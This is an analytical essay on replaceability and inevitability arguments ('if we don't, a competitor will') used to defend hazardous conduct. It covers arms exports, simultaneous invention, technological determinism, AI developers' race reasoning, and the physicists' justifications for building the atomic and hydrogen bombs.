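# Inevitability and "if we don't, a competitor will" arguments for hazardous conduct

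## The argument, its premises and its versions

People who make or sell dangerous things often defend themselves by saying that somebody else would do it if they stopped. In September 2014 police in Hong Kong used tear gas against unarmed protesters. A British company had been selling the gas to Hong Kong under government licence. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point" and said the police "could buy CS gas from the US", as The Guardian's *UK firm that sold teargas to Hong Kong to review sales policy* (2014) reported. Tony Blair, then prime minister, made the same argument about Britain's whole defence industry in July 2002. He said Britain could shut the industry down, but the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* criticises his remark.

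This is the replaceability argument: the claim that an act is permissible, or at least excusable, because someone else would do the same thing if the agent refused. The political theorist James Christensen calls it the "inconsequence argument", and Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, notes that defenders of arms sales to apartheid South Africa relied on it too. Those who use it rarely spell it out. In full it has four steps:

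1. If we refuse, another will do the same.
2. So refusing makes the outcome no better.
3. Conduct is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
4. So our conduct is not wrong.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine. Premise 3 is a moral principle that speakers nearly always leave unstated, as Hammond did. The conclusion, 4, follows from 2 and 3, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise or deny that 2 follows from 1.

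The inevitability argument has the same structure, but replaces premise 1 with a much stronger claim, that the technology or product will exist whatever anyone chooses. Suppose only two countries sold tear gas. Each could truthfully say that the other would fill the order, so premise 1 would be true of each seller, but the inevitability claim would be false because the two together could end the trade. The inevitability claim is also harder to check, because someone who makes it need not name anyone who would act. A seller who relies on premise 1 must have a *replacement* in mind (the person, firm or state that would act instead), and Hammond named his. Others can then ask whether that replacement has the goods and is willing to sell them.

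### How much difference a refusal makes

Premise 2 is a claim about counterfactual difference, the gap between what happens if the agent acts and what would happen if the agent refused. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could work for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, a slightly less able candidate would take it and save nine. Sophie's counterfactual difference is therefore one life a week. The replaceability argument applies the same subtraction to harm, and in its pure form it requires the difference to be zero.

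The expected counterfactual difference an agent makes is hard to reduce to zero. Let H be the harm the agent would do, R the harm the replacement would do, and p the probability that the replacement steps in. If nobody besides the replacement would cause the harm, the expected difference is H − pR. If a rival would do exactly as much harm but is only 90 per cent likely to step in, the agent adds a tenth of H in expectation, which is a great deal when H is a massacre. The formula holds only if the agent's going ahead keeps the replacement out. If the buyer would take weapons from both sellers, the rival's sales happen either way and the agent adds the whole of H.

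Christensen argues that an arms exporter cannot claim a sale changes nothing just because other suppliers exist. The exporter would also have to know how much those suppliers are offering and when, whether they can meet the demand, whether their own governments might refuse or revoke a licence, and what they charge. A lower price alone can make a difference. If Britain undersells the United States in Bahrain, the Bahraini government may spend the savings on more weapons. Some British export licences set no limit on quantity and leave no record of value, including one that covered sales of tear gas and other riot-control equipment to Hong Kong in 2015. A government that does not know what it has exported can hardly know that the sale made no difference. Christensen would presume that a sale does make a difference, because a buyer usually picks a supplier for some reason, such as better quality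 or a lower price, and buys weapons in order to use them on people.

Labour markets raise a similar difficulty. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn observes that many firms have no fixed number of posts and hire every qualified person they can find. Someone who joins such a firm adds to its workforce without displacing anyone.

Even if an equivalent replacement were certain, that would not quite establish premise 2, because refusing can have effects of its own, for instance on colleagues. Glover (2003) makes this point in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay on making no difference.

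Christensen distinguishes the seller who says afterwards that "the sale did not make a difference" from the seller who says beforehand that it will not. He imagines an exporter who concludes from the evidence that nobody else is offering these weapons on these terms, sells them anyway, and later discovers that rivals had been offering them all along. The sale changed nothing, but the exporter ignored strong evidence that it would. The distinction matters for historical cases, because people can defend a decision with facts that those who made it did not have. What the decision-makers had reason to believe at the time is the fairer test of their conduct, though it does not show whether premise 1 was true.

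### Judging conduct apart from its outcome

Premise 3 belongs to consequentialism, the family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends on its outcome. Most consequentialists compare an act with its alternatives, so they have trouble condemning it if the alternative is just as bad. Butterflies and Wheels denies that even consequentialists can use the argument, because an act with a bad consequence is wrong whatever anyone else would have done, but most consequentialists don't reason that way. They can resist the argument, but mostly by finding further consequences. Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader's question on the site AskPhilosophers, suggests that someone who does the deed may become more willing to commit other injustices. That objection challenges premise 2, not premise 3.

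Non-consequentialists hold that an act can be wrong for reasons other than its outcome, such as what it does to a victim or what it means for the agent's own integrity. Philosophers often call such views deontological, especially when they rest on duties and prohibitions. Christensen borrows a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros to show how sharply consequentialists and non-consequentialists can disagree. A soldier is going to kill a villager. He will let Jim, a traveller, do the killing instead, and if Jim does, the soldier will give him some jellybeans that would otherwise go to waste. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts. Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill the villager, and most readers will probably agree. If it is wrong, premise 3 is false as a general principle.

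Replacement may still matter morally. In Bernard Williams's older case, which Tadros adapted, the soldier is about to kill twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if Jim shoots one. Many non-consequentialists allow Jim to shoot, partly because that villager would die anyway. They would not let him kill someone from the next village whom the soldier had no plan to harm. Christensen adds that in the jellybean case Jim kills as a means of getting the sweets, whereas an arms dealer foresees harm but usually gets paid whether or not anyone fires the weapons. The verdict on Jim therefore does not automatically apply to the dealer.

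A speaker who says "someone else would have done it" may be offering an excuse rather than a justification. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, while an excuse concedes the wrong and reduces the blame. The distinction owes much to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who held in *A Plea for Excuses* that to justify an action is to deny that it was wrong, and to excuse it is to deny that the agent was responsible for it. The legal philosopher John Gardner holds in *The Mark of Responsibility* that people who justify themselves claim to have acted for adequate reasons, while people who offer an excuse admit that they did not.

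The standard form ends in a justification, since step 4 denies any wrong. The bare argument is weaker as an excuse than it sounds. Excuses normally depend on the agent's own situation, such as pressure or ignorance, and the presence of a willing rival is evidence of neither. Butterflies and Wheels gives the example of a group of young men who come across an old person alone. One of them is determined to commit robbery and can't be talked out of it. If one of his friends commits the robbery instead, the friend is not blameless. People whom a regime threatens with death unless they take part in its crimes do have an excuse, but it comes from the threat, not from the willingness of others to take their place.

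### Four versions

Under the one slogan speakers make four different claims, and evidence for one may do nothing for another.

Hammond gave the plainest version of the argument, that the replacement would do the same. Its defender has to show that H − pR is zero or close to it, which involves details of quantity, price and timing, and then has to defend premise 3. If both steps succeed, the result is a full justification. If premise 3 fails, very little is left, because the speaker offered only a harmless substitution.

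Others claim that the replacement would do *worse*. This changes premise 2, since refusing would now make the outcome worse, and it gives the speaker a positive reason to go ahead. In MacAskill's example, Sophie takes a well-paid engineering job at a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her salary. The company's emissions would be about the same if another engineer had the job, but that engineer would probably donate little. In the notation above, the defender needs pR to be greater than H. If the firm is half as dangerous as its rival, the defender therefore needs better than even odds that the rival would take its place. The firm must also keep the rival out or make it behave better, because two firms running side by side do more harm than one. AI developers have used this version. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*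 (Amodei 2026) that the company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist.

If this succeeds, it would justify the conduct as a lesser evil without relying on premise 3. Many non-consequentialists accept such justifications in some cases, such as that of Jim and the twenty villagers, but they require strong proof. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses whether a company may mistreat a digital copy of a human brain for the greater good. It notes that people have committed many atrocities in the name of benefits to their own group, and recommends scepticism by default.

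A third group of speakers say that refusing would ruin them and achieve nothing. They fear unilateral restraint, which means stopping or slowing without assurance that rivals will do the same. Glover mentions a state that disarms alone under a balance of terror and may be annihilated as a result. In the AI industry, the fear is usually about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Anyone making this argument must prove that refusing would be ruinous as well as futile, and people with money at stake tend to overstate the ruin. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI.

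This version works best as an excuse. Morality may ask for sacrifices, but we blame people less for declining to make a huge one that protects nobody. If the sacrifice is large enough, one might even argue that there was no duty to make it, which would turn the excuse into a justification. Either way, the argument covers only the refusal to stop *alone*. It gives no reason to refuse to promise to stop or slow if named others do so too. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes Anthropic as saying something close to this, that it expects it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fear of ruin doesn't count against common rules either. Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, argues that it is close to the textbook reason for having them, since rules can remove the penalty for behaving well.

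The last claim, the inevitability argument proper, is that nobody can stop the technology. It needs the most proof, because its defender must rule out law, treaty and joint refusal as well as individual conscience. Even if it is true, premise 2 does not follow, because a technology that is bound to arrive may still arrive ten years later, in smaller quantities or with better safeguards, depending on what people do. One can think a technology is inevitable and still think conduct matters a great deal. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", and wrote ten months later that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Karpf (2026) rejects inevitability itself, arguing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes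 what the market rewards.

If someone could prove that a thing was coming in exactly the same form regardless, premise 3 would again yield a justification. In practice, people more often invoke inevitability as an excuse in Austin's sense, disowning responsibility by suggesting that they had no choice. This excuse poorly fits a firm that chose to enter the field, because the firm could have declined to make the product even if it was going to exist anyway.

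Speakers often combine several of these claims, and some combinations are inconsistent. For example, the same rival cannot both do exactly what we would do and do something much worse.

Five cases test different parts of the argument. The atomic bomb tests premise 1 where the feared replacement was an enemy state working in secret, since many of the physicists who built the bomb believed that Germany might build one first. Fossil fuels test how far premise 2 holds, because coal companies have argued in court that other mines would make up for whatever they left in the ground, and economists can estimate how much. Arms sales test premise 1 in a market with several known suppliers. Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023) recounts that the Trump administration relied on this premise in 2019, when lawmakers voted to suspend transfers to Saudi Arabia and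 the United Arab Emirates. Napalm, which Dow Chemical made for American forces in Vietnam, tests premise 3, because protesters objected to Dow's making it even though other firms could make it too. AI tests premises 1 and 2 where several developers each point to the others as their likely replacements.

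## What it means to call a technology inevitable

A speaker who calls a technology inevitable may mean any of three things. The weakest is the some-day claim, that the technology will eventually exist. The no-delay claim is that it will arrive at about the same time and in much the same form even if the speaker's own firm or country refuses to develop it. The no-stopping claim is that nobody could delay it for long, even if governments and firms tried together.

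The some-day claim does not support premise 2, since a refusal may still delay a technology that is bound to arrive. The defender therefore needs the no-delay claim or the no-stopping claim, but most of the evidence people cite for inevitability supports only the some-day claim.

### Technological determinism

People who think a technology is inevitable often hold some form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes society more than people's choices do. Only the first claim bears on inevitability. Someone who accepts the second might think that factories transform any society that builds them, but still think that societies can choose not to build them.

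In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) defended a moderate version of the whole view. He argued that technology advances along a single path, so a society must master the hand-mill before the steam-mill, and electricity before nuclear power. His evidence was that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time, technology rarely leaps ahead (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500), and scientists can predict its broad capabilities decades in advance. He attributed this sequence to what a society knows and can manufacture. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. A useful engine required large, accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting a piston to one in the eighteenth century.

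Heilbroner's sequence concerns the order in which technologies arrive. He attached no dates to it and limited it to societies that want such technology. He thought incentives and government policy affect where technology advances. France and later, independently, England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system failed in both countries for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, which had government support and expensive labour. Heilbroner claimed only a prima facie case for his sequence. He tied the problem of determinism to a period in which the means of controlling technology were "still rudimentary", which suggests that people could build better ones.

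The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three ideas called technological determinism. On the normative account, a society lets efficiency and productivity override its political and ethical standards, and technology then appears to run itself. On the unintended consequences account, technologies have effects that nobody foresaw or can control. On the nomological account, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow society only one future course. The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the essay collection of that name, reports that Bimber counted only the nomological account as determinism and thought that any theory of history meeting its standard was implausible. The review gives Heilbroner's essay as an example of the nomological account, though Heilbroner allowed so many exceptions that his essay fits awkwardly.

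Only the nomological account would establish that a technology is inevitable. If a technology looks unstoppable because a society has put efficiency first, the society can change its priorities. Unforeseen effects may excuse people who built something harmful, but they don't show that anyone had to build it.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, that does not require technology to have any inner logic. Groups adopt different technologies and organise themselves around them in different ways, and some of these combinations win wars or create wealth. Groups that reject the successful combinations lose territory or markets, or copy their rivals to avoid losing them. Eventually the successful technologies spread nearly everywhere, including to places where most people disliked them. *Technological Change and the International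 System* supports part of this with two centuries of data. Countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, which the study attributes to fear of attack or coercion.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the no-delay claim, because it gives a reason to expect replacements. If a weapon confers an advantage, some rival has a motive to build it. But competition only selects technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them. A product can be dangerous and profitable for one company without states needing it to survive. Dafoe also thinks determinism fits large scales better than small ones. The spread of firearms over several centuries is poor evidence about whether a particular factory would have opened in a particular year. And if competition forces states to adopt a technology, an agreement that limits competition can relieve the pressure.

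*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) gives a careful version of the some-day claim, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". The condition concerns research as a whole, so the conjecture does not cover a civilisation that collapses or gives up science. It does cover one that merely neglects a single technology, because Bostrom expects general progress to make the neglected work so easy that a tiny effort will eventually succeed. He admits that the conjecture could be false, because some possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people try, or people might never develop it even though other research continues. A successful permanent ban would be a counterexample of the second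 kind.

Bostrom's argument gives a firm little defense for its conduct, because he gives no date by which a capability must arrive and accepts that funding decisions can bring it sooner and that people who obtain it may never use it. He also says that someone could accept his view of technology's importance and still think that the Industrial Revolution might not have happened if history were rerun.

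### Simultaneous invention

The most commonly cited evidence for inevitability is that several people often invent the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, drew on a list of 148 such cases and concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, argues that two or more independent teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Kelly (2010) suggests that if history ran again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

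A list of inventions that several people made independently cannot show how common such inventions are, because it leaves out those that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* makes this point and looks for studies that count both. A shared database holds nearly every protein structure that structural biologists work out, and more than one team had independently worked on about 2.9 per cent of the proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that about 2.5 per cent of research projects get scooped.

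Clancy then applies these rates to an idea whose discoverer drops it. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that it remains unpublished after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Ideas that look important in advance attract more people, and at 10 per cent a year that chance falls to 12 per cent.

The same arithmetic shows how much the some-day and no-delay claims differ. If the annual chance of discovery is constant and above zero, somebody will almost certainly make the discovery eventually. But the average wait is ten years if the chance is 10 per cent and fifty years if it is 2 per cent. Clancy warns that the chance could rise or fall as the surrounding science develops.

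Major inventions tend to have more people who could have replaced the inventor than the average paper has people who could have replaced its author. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, searched for rival efforts behind about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found some for 105 of them, and in 72 cases more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The other 118 inventions, over 60 per cent, had no second success or near-success. The true number of potential replacements was probably higher than these figures suggest, because people tend to stop trying to invent what already exists. However, some of the rivals Potter counts were far from having a working invention. For the transistor, which Bell Labs sought to patent in 1948, he counts the physicist Julius Lilienfeld. Lilienfeld filed for a patent on a similar idea in 1926 but almost certainly could not have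 built a working device with the materials of the time.

These studies support the no-delay claim when one inventor among many refuses to pursue something that people clearly want. Gray, for example, was only hours behind Bell with the telephone. The studies support the claim much less for a large company or a government, whose withdrawal may remove many of the potential inventors and their funding. They provide little evidence about the no-stopping claim, because they record what happened when people were trying to invent things rather than prevent them.

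The sociologist Robert Merton, who collected 261 multiple discoveries, wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Attention depends partly on money, law, and what colleagues are doing. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when enemy countries' journals arrived more than a year late and the two sides' scientists increasingly wrote about different topics. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians worked extensively on a kind of problem that had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for twenty years, though he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer.

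### Technologies that people did not pursue

Lists of inventions also omit every technology that nobody developed. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts collected some of these, including human cloning, genetic modification of human beings, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate on a large scale). Each offers somebody profit, prestige or national advantage, but companies and states had mostly not pursued them when she wrote.

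Grace also mentions vaccines against group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat and can lead to rheumatic heart disease. In the 1960s researchers gave an experimental vaccine to 21 siblings of patients with rheumatic fever. Two of the children then developed rheumatic fever and a third probably did, and doctors suspected the vaccine. In 1979 the US Food and Drug Administration barred group A streptococcus from a class of bacterial vaccines. The rule concerned older products, but many researchers read it as an obstacle to new ones. Trials in people resumed only around the end of the 1990s. The agency revoked the rule in December 2005, when the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year.

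The rule was only one cause of the delay. The bacterium has many strains, which makes a vaccine hard to design, and most of its victims live in poor countries, where manufacturers expect little profit. Still, a safety scare and one country's regulator helped delay a badly needed vaccine for decades, and no other country produced one. The delay was probably a disaster. It also shows that a large need does not guarantee that others will develop a technology when one country holds back.

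The American supersonic airliner had well-funded rivals. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. President Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963. Its supporters warned that if the United States did not build a supersonic airliner, airlines would buy one from abroad, and the government forecast a market for about 500 aircraft by 1990. Opponents objected to the cost, the environmental damage and, above all, the sonic booms, which the government had tested on the residents of Oklahoma City for six months in 1964. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, and the aircraft, which Boeing was developing, never flew.

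The rivals went ahead. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months in 1977 and 1978. Concorde entered service in 1976, but airlines flew only 14, partly because the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Supersonic passenger travel ended when Concorde retired in 2003. Supporters of the American programme were right that somebody else would build such an aircraft, but the rival fleets were tiny compared with the one they had planned. The Senate's decision doesn't explain the whole difference, since high fuel prices would probably have kept an American fleet well below 500 anyway. Supersonic passenger travel may return. A prototype built by the American company Boom broke the sound barrier in January 2025.

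In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume. This is evidence against the claim that a technology cannot be stopped, but only weak evidence, because the pause was short and the research community was small.

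A believer in inevitability can reply that all these technologies have only been delayed. That reply gives up the claim that they can't be delayed and keeps only the claim that they will arrive some day. A better reply is that none of them gave a state a decisive military advantage, and Dafoe's mechanism should be strongest for technologies that do.

### Tacit knowledge and "uninventing" the bomb

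Nuclear weapons do give such an advantage, and people often say that nobody can uninvent them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi questioned this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers, who said they relied on judgement that took years to develop. They also compared national programmes and found that most later countries took longer to build the bomb than the wartime American project did, even though they knew that a bomb was possible and some had help from spies or allies. If written information were enough, these countries should have been much faster.

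MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons, and the last designers retired without training successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense. Building them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

The United States has since lost some of this knowledge by accident. In the 2000s it needed more of a classified warhead material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records of how to make the material, and most of the people who understood the process had left. Making Fogbank again took years and cost tens of millions of dollars.

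There is evidence on the other side too. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. However, they did not have to obtain the plutonium or build the device, which takes a great deal of tacit knowledge. Losing that knowledge would delay the bomb's return but not prevent it permanently, since people would still remember that the bomb had worked. Even a temporary delay would contradict the no-delay claim. The same reasoning applies to more ordinary replacements, where a rival may have the blueprint and the money but not the people who know how to make the technology work.

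### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Merton also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", in 1948, for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it is failing and withdraw their money.

The belief that a technology is inevitable can make it so. Suppose three companies would each prefer that nobody build a dangerous product, but would rather build it than let a rival have it alone. If each expects the others to hold back, nobody builds it. If each expects the others to go ahead, all three build it, and each can then point to the other two as proof that the product was coming anyway. Each is right that it could not have prevented the product by holding back alone, but only because all three expected the others to build it.

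Forecasts can also turn into targets. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chipmakers came to treat "Moore's law" as a schedule, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps setting out what its members would have to achieve and by when. A company that fell behind could expect its competitors to be on time. The prediction held so long partly because thousands of engineers were working to meet it, though it also had to be physically possible.

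Belief in inevitability also affects people outside the industry. Legislators who think a technology is coming regardless will debate how to adapt to it rather than whether to permit it. Dotson (2015) argues that determinist beliefs benefit a narrow elite because they discourage the public from steering technology democratically. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who write that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

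A large developer that publicly calls its technology inevitable gives rivals a reason to hurry and regulators a reason to give up. If they do, the developer can't treat the technology's arrival as independent evidence that its own choices made no difference, because its prediction may have helped bring that arrival about.

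## How physicists justified building the atomic and hydrogen bombs

The American atomic bomb project grew out of fear that Germany would build such a weapon. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in December 1938, and the Nuclear Museum recounts that this alarmed several physicists who had left fascist Europe, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi. In 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter about the danger. Szilard wrote most of the letter, according to *The Atomic Bomb*.

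The physicists' argument differed from the arms seller's. A British sale of tear gas to Hong Kong may take the order from an American firm, but an American bomb would not stop Germany from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb in Britain and then at Los Alamos, thought the Allies needed a bomb so that they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used its own. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces a passage in which he adds that he never envisaged the Allies using it, even against the Germans. His reasoning doesn't depend on premise 3, because he believed that refusing would make the outcome much worse.

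The case for building the bomb before Germany did depends heavily on how likely a German bomb was. Let p be the chance that Germany gets a bomb, L the loss if Germany alone has one, and d the fraction of that loss that an Allied bomb would prevent. Building the Allied bomb is then worthwhile if p × d × L exceeds the harm it does. Since L might include losing the war to Hitler, the physicists might have been justified even if they thought the chance of a German bomb was only 5 per cent. But if p falls almost to zero, this justification disappears, and building the bomb needs another one.

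### The German programme and what the Allies knew

Fear of a German bomb peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about the German programme, but he assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and might have started earlier. The warning also suited him, since he wanted the American project to go faster.

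The Germans knew that a bomb was possible. But in 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans concluded that building one would take an immense effort that they could not spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued a fairly small programme of reactor research. When captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, most of them at first refused to believe it. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes secret recordings made by their British captors, in which Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, suggested that "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it" was bluffing.

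Premise 1 was therefore false of Germany for most of the Manhattan Project. The physicists may still have been right to act on it in 1939, or even in early 1942, because Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, and nobody in America could see what the Germans were doing.

The belief that Germany might be ahead became harder to defend as evidence came in. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy inside German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. It could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German bomb seemed unlikely, but that the Allies could not accept this conclusion as final while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong. It is very hard to prove that a secret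 project doesn't exist, so Groves's standard would have kept the race going almost regardless of what the British found. He had set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943, more than a year after the Americans began spending on the assumption that Germany might be ahead.

In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that it *had been* in one. According to HistoryNet, Allied troops entered Strasbourg that November with a scientific intelligence team led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who found papers there, including correspondence with Heisenberg. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

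### Why most of them stayed

Rotblat explained why he left the bomb project in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, part of which appears as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat was shocked but stayed on because he still feared that the Germans might find a shortcut. When he learned late that year that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, but his motives may have been more mixed. Rotblat had left his wife behind in Poland, and he and the leader of the British delegation agreed to give his worry about her as the official reason for his leaving. He describes this as a cover story, but Wellerstein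 notes that a biographer has discussed other factors in his departure.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked why they did not leave too. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others said the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought these groups were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide what to do with their work. He was recalling conversations from four decades earlier, and when he left, security officers had forbidden him to discuss his departure, so his account can't establish how many people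 held each view.

None of these answers involves a rival with a bomb. The physicists had started in order to deter a German attack, but by 1945 they were finishing a weapon for use against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one. If the bomb would save lives by shortening the war, that was a weighty reason and might have justified finishing it. But that claim needed a defence separate from the fear of Germany, including an answer to whether Japan would have surrendered without the bomb. Curiosity and fear for one's career hardly justify anything on this scale, though fear for one's career may partly excuse a junior physicist.

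In June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which opposed a surprise attack on Japan. The committee wrote that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for building the bomb so quickly. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It argued that using the bomb without warning would make it much harder to persuade other countries to accept international control.

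Franck and his colleagues also considered what to do if control failed and an arms race was inevitable. In that case, they wrote, the United States had every reason to delay its start. The country was ahead and needed five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, while its rivals would move more slowly if they had to guess whether a bomb worked. The belief that a race was inevitable therefore supported keeping the bomb secret, but they did not propose that the United States stop making bombs if there was no agreement.

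The Franck Report of June 1945 predicted that the arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. Stalin had approved a small atomic project during the war, and he gave it the highest priority in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. It would very likely have built one eventually anyway, but the American bomb helped make it the urgent rival that people cited in the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

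Szilard had feared a German bomb as much as anyone. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, he and 69 colleagues asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused surrender terms made public in detail. Szilard (1945) wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that America's lead in atomic power brought an "obligation of restraint". Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

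Szilard (1945) addressed the replaceability argument more directly in the letter he sent with an earlier draft, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. Many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes. The Germans' defence was that protest "would have been of no avail", and Szilard thought this hardly acceptable even though protesters in Germany had risked their freedom and their lives. American scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He admitted that the petition might have little chance of changing anything but asked people to sign it anyway. He therefore rejected the idea that conduct matters only if it changes the outcome. This is consistent with his having done so much to start the project because of a rival, since the danger that had moved him in 1939 was gone by 1945.

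### The debate over the Super

An atomic bomb of the kind used in 1945 splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which physicists then called the Super, uses such a bomb to make light atoms fuse, and can release a thousand times as much energy. Theoretical work on the Super had continued at low priority since the war. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. On 5 October, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort to "get ahead with the Super".

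The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of nine scientists, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none endorsed a high-priority programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Its members opposed the effort because there was no limit to how large such a bomb could be, and because using it would kill civilians on a far greater scale than before. But in the same report they recommended increasing the production of bomb material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield.

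Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrongly doubted that the Soviets would have one within a decade. Their main answer to the claim that the Soviets would build it anyway was that American work on the Super would not deter them, and that if they ever used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reprisal. This answer did not rely on their forecast, and it implied that Premise 1 could be true without giving the United States a reason to build one.

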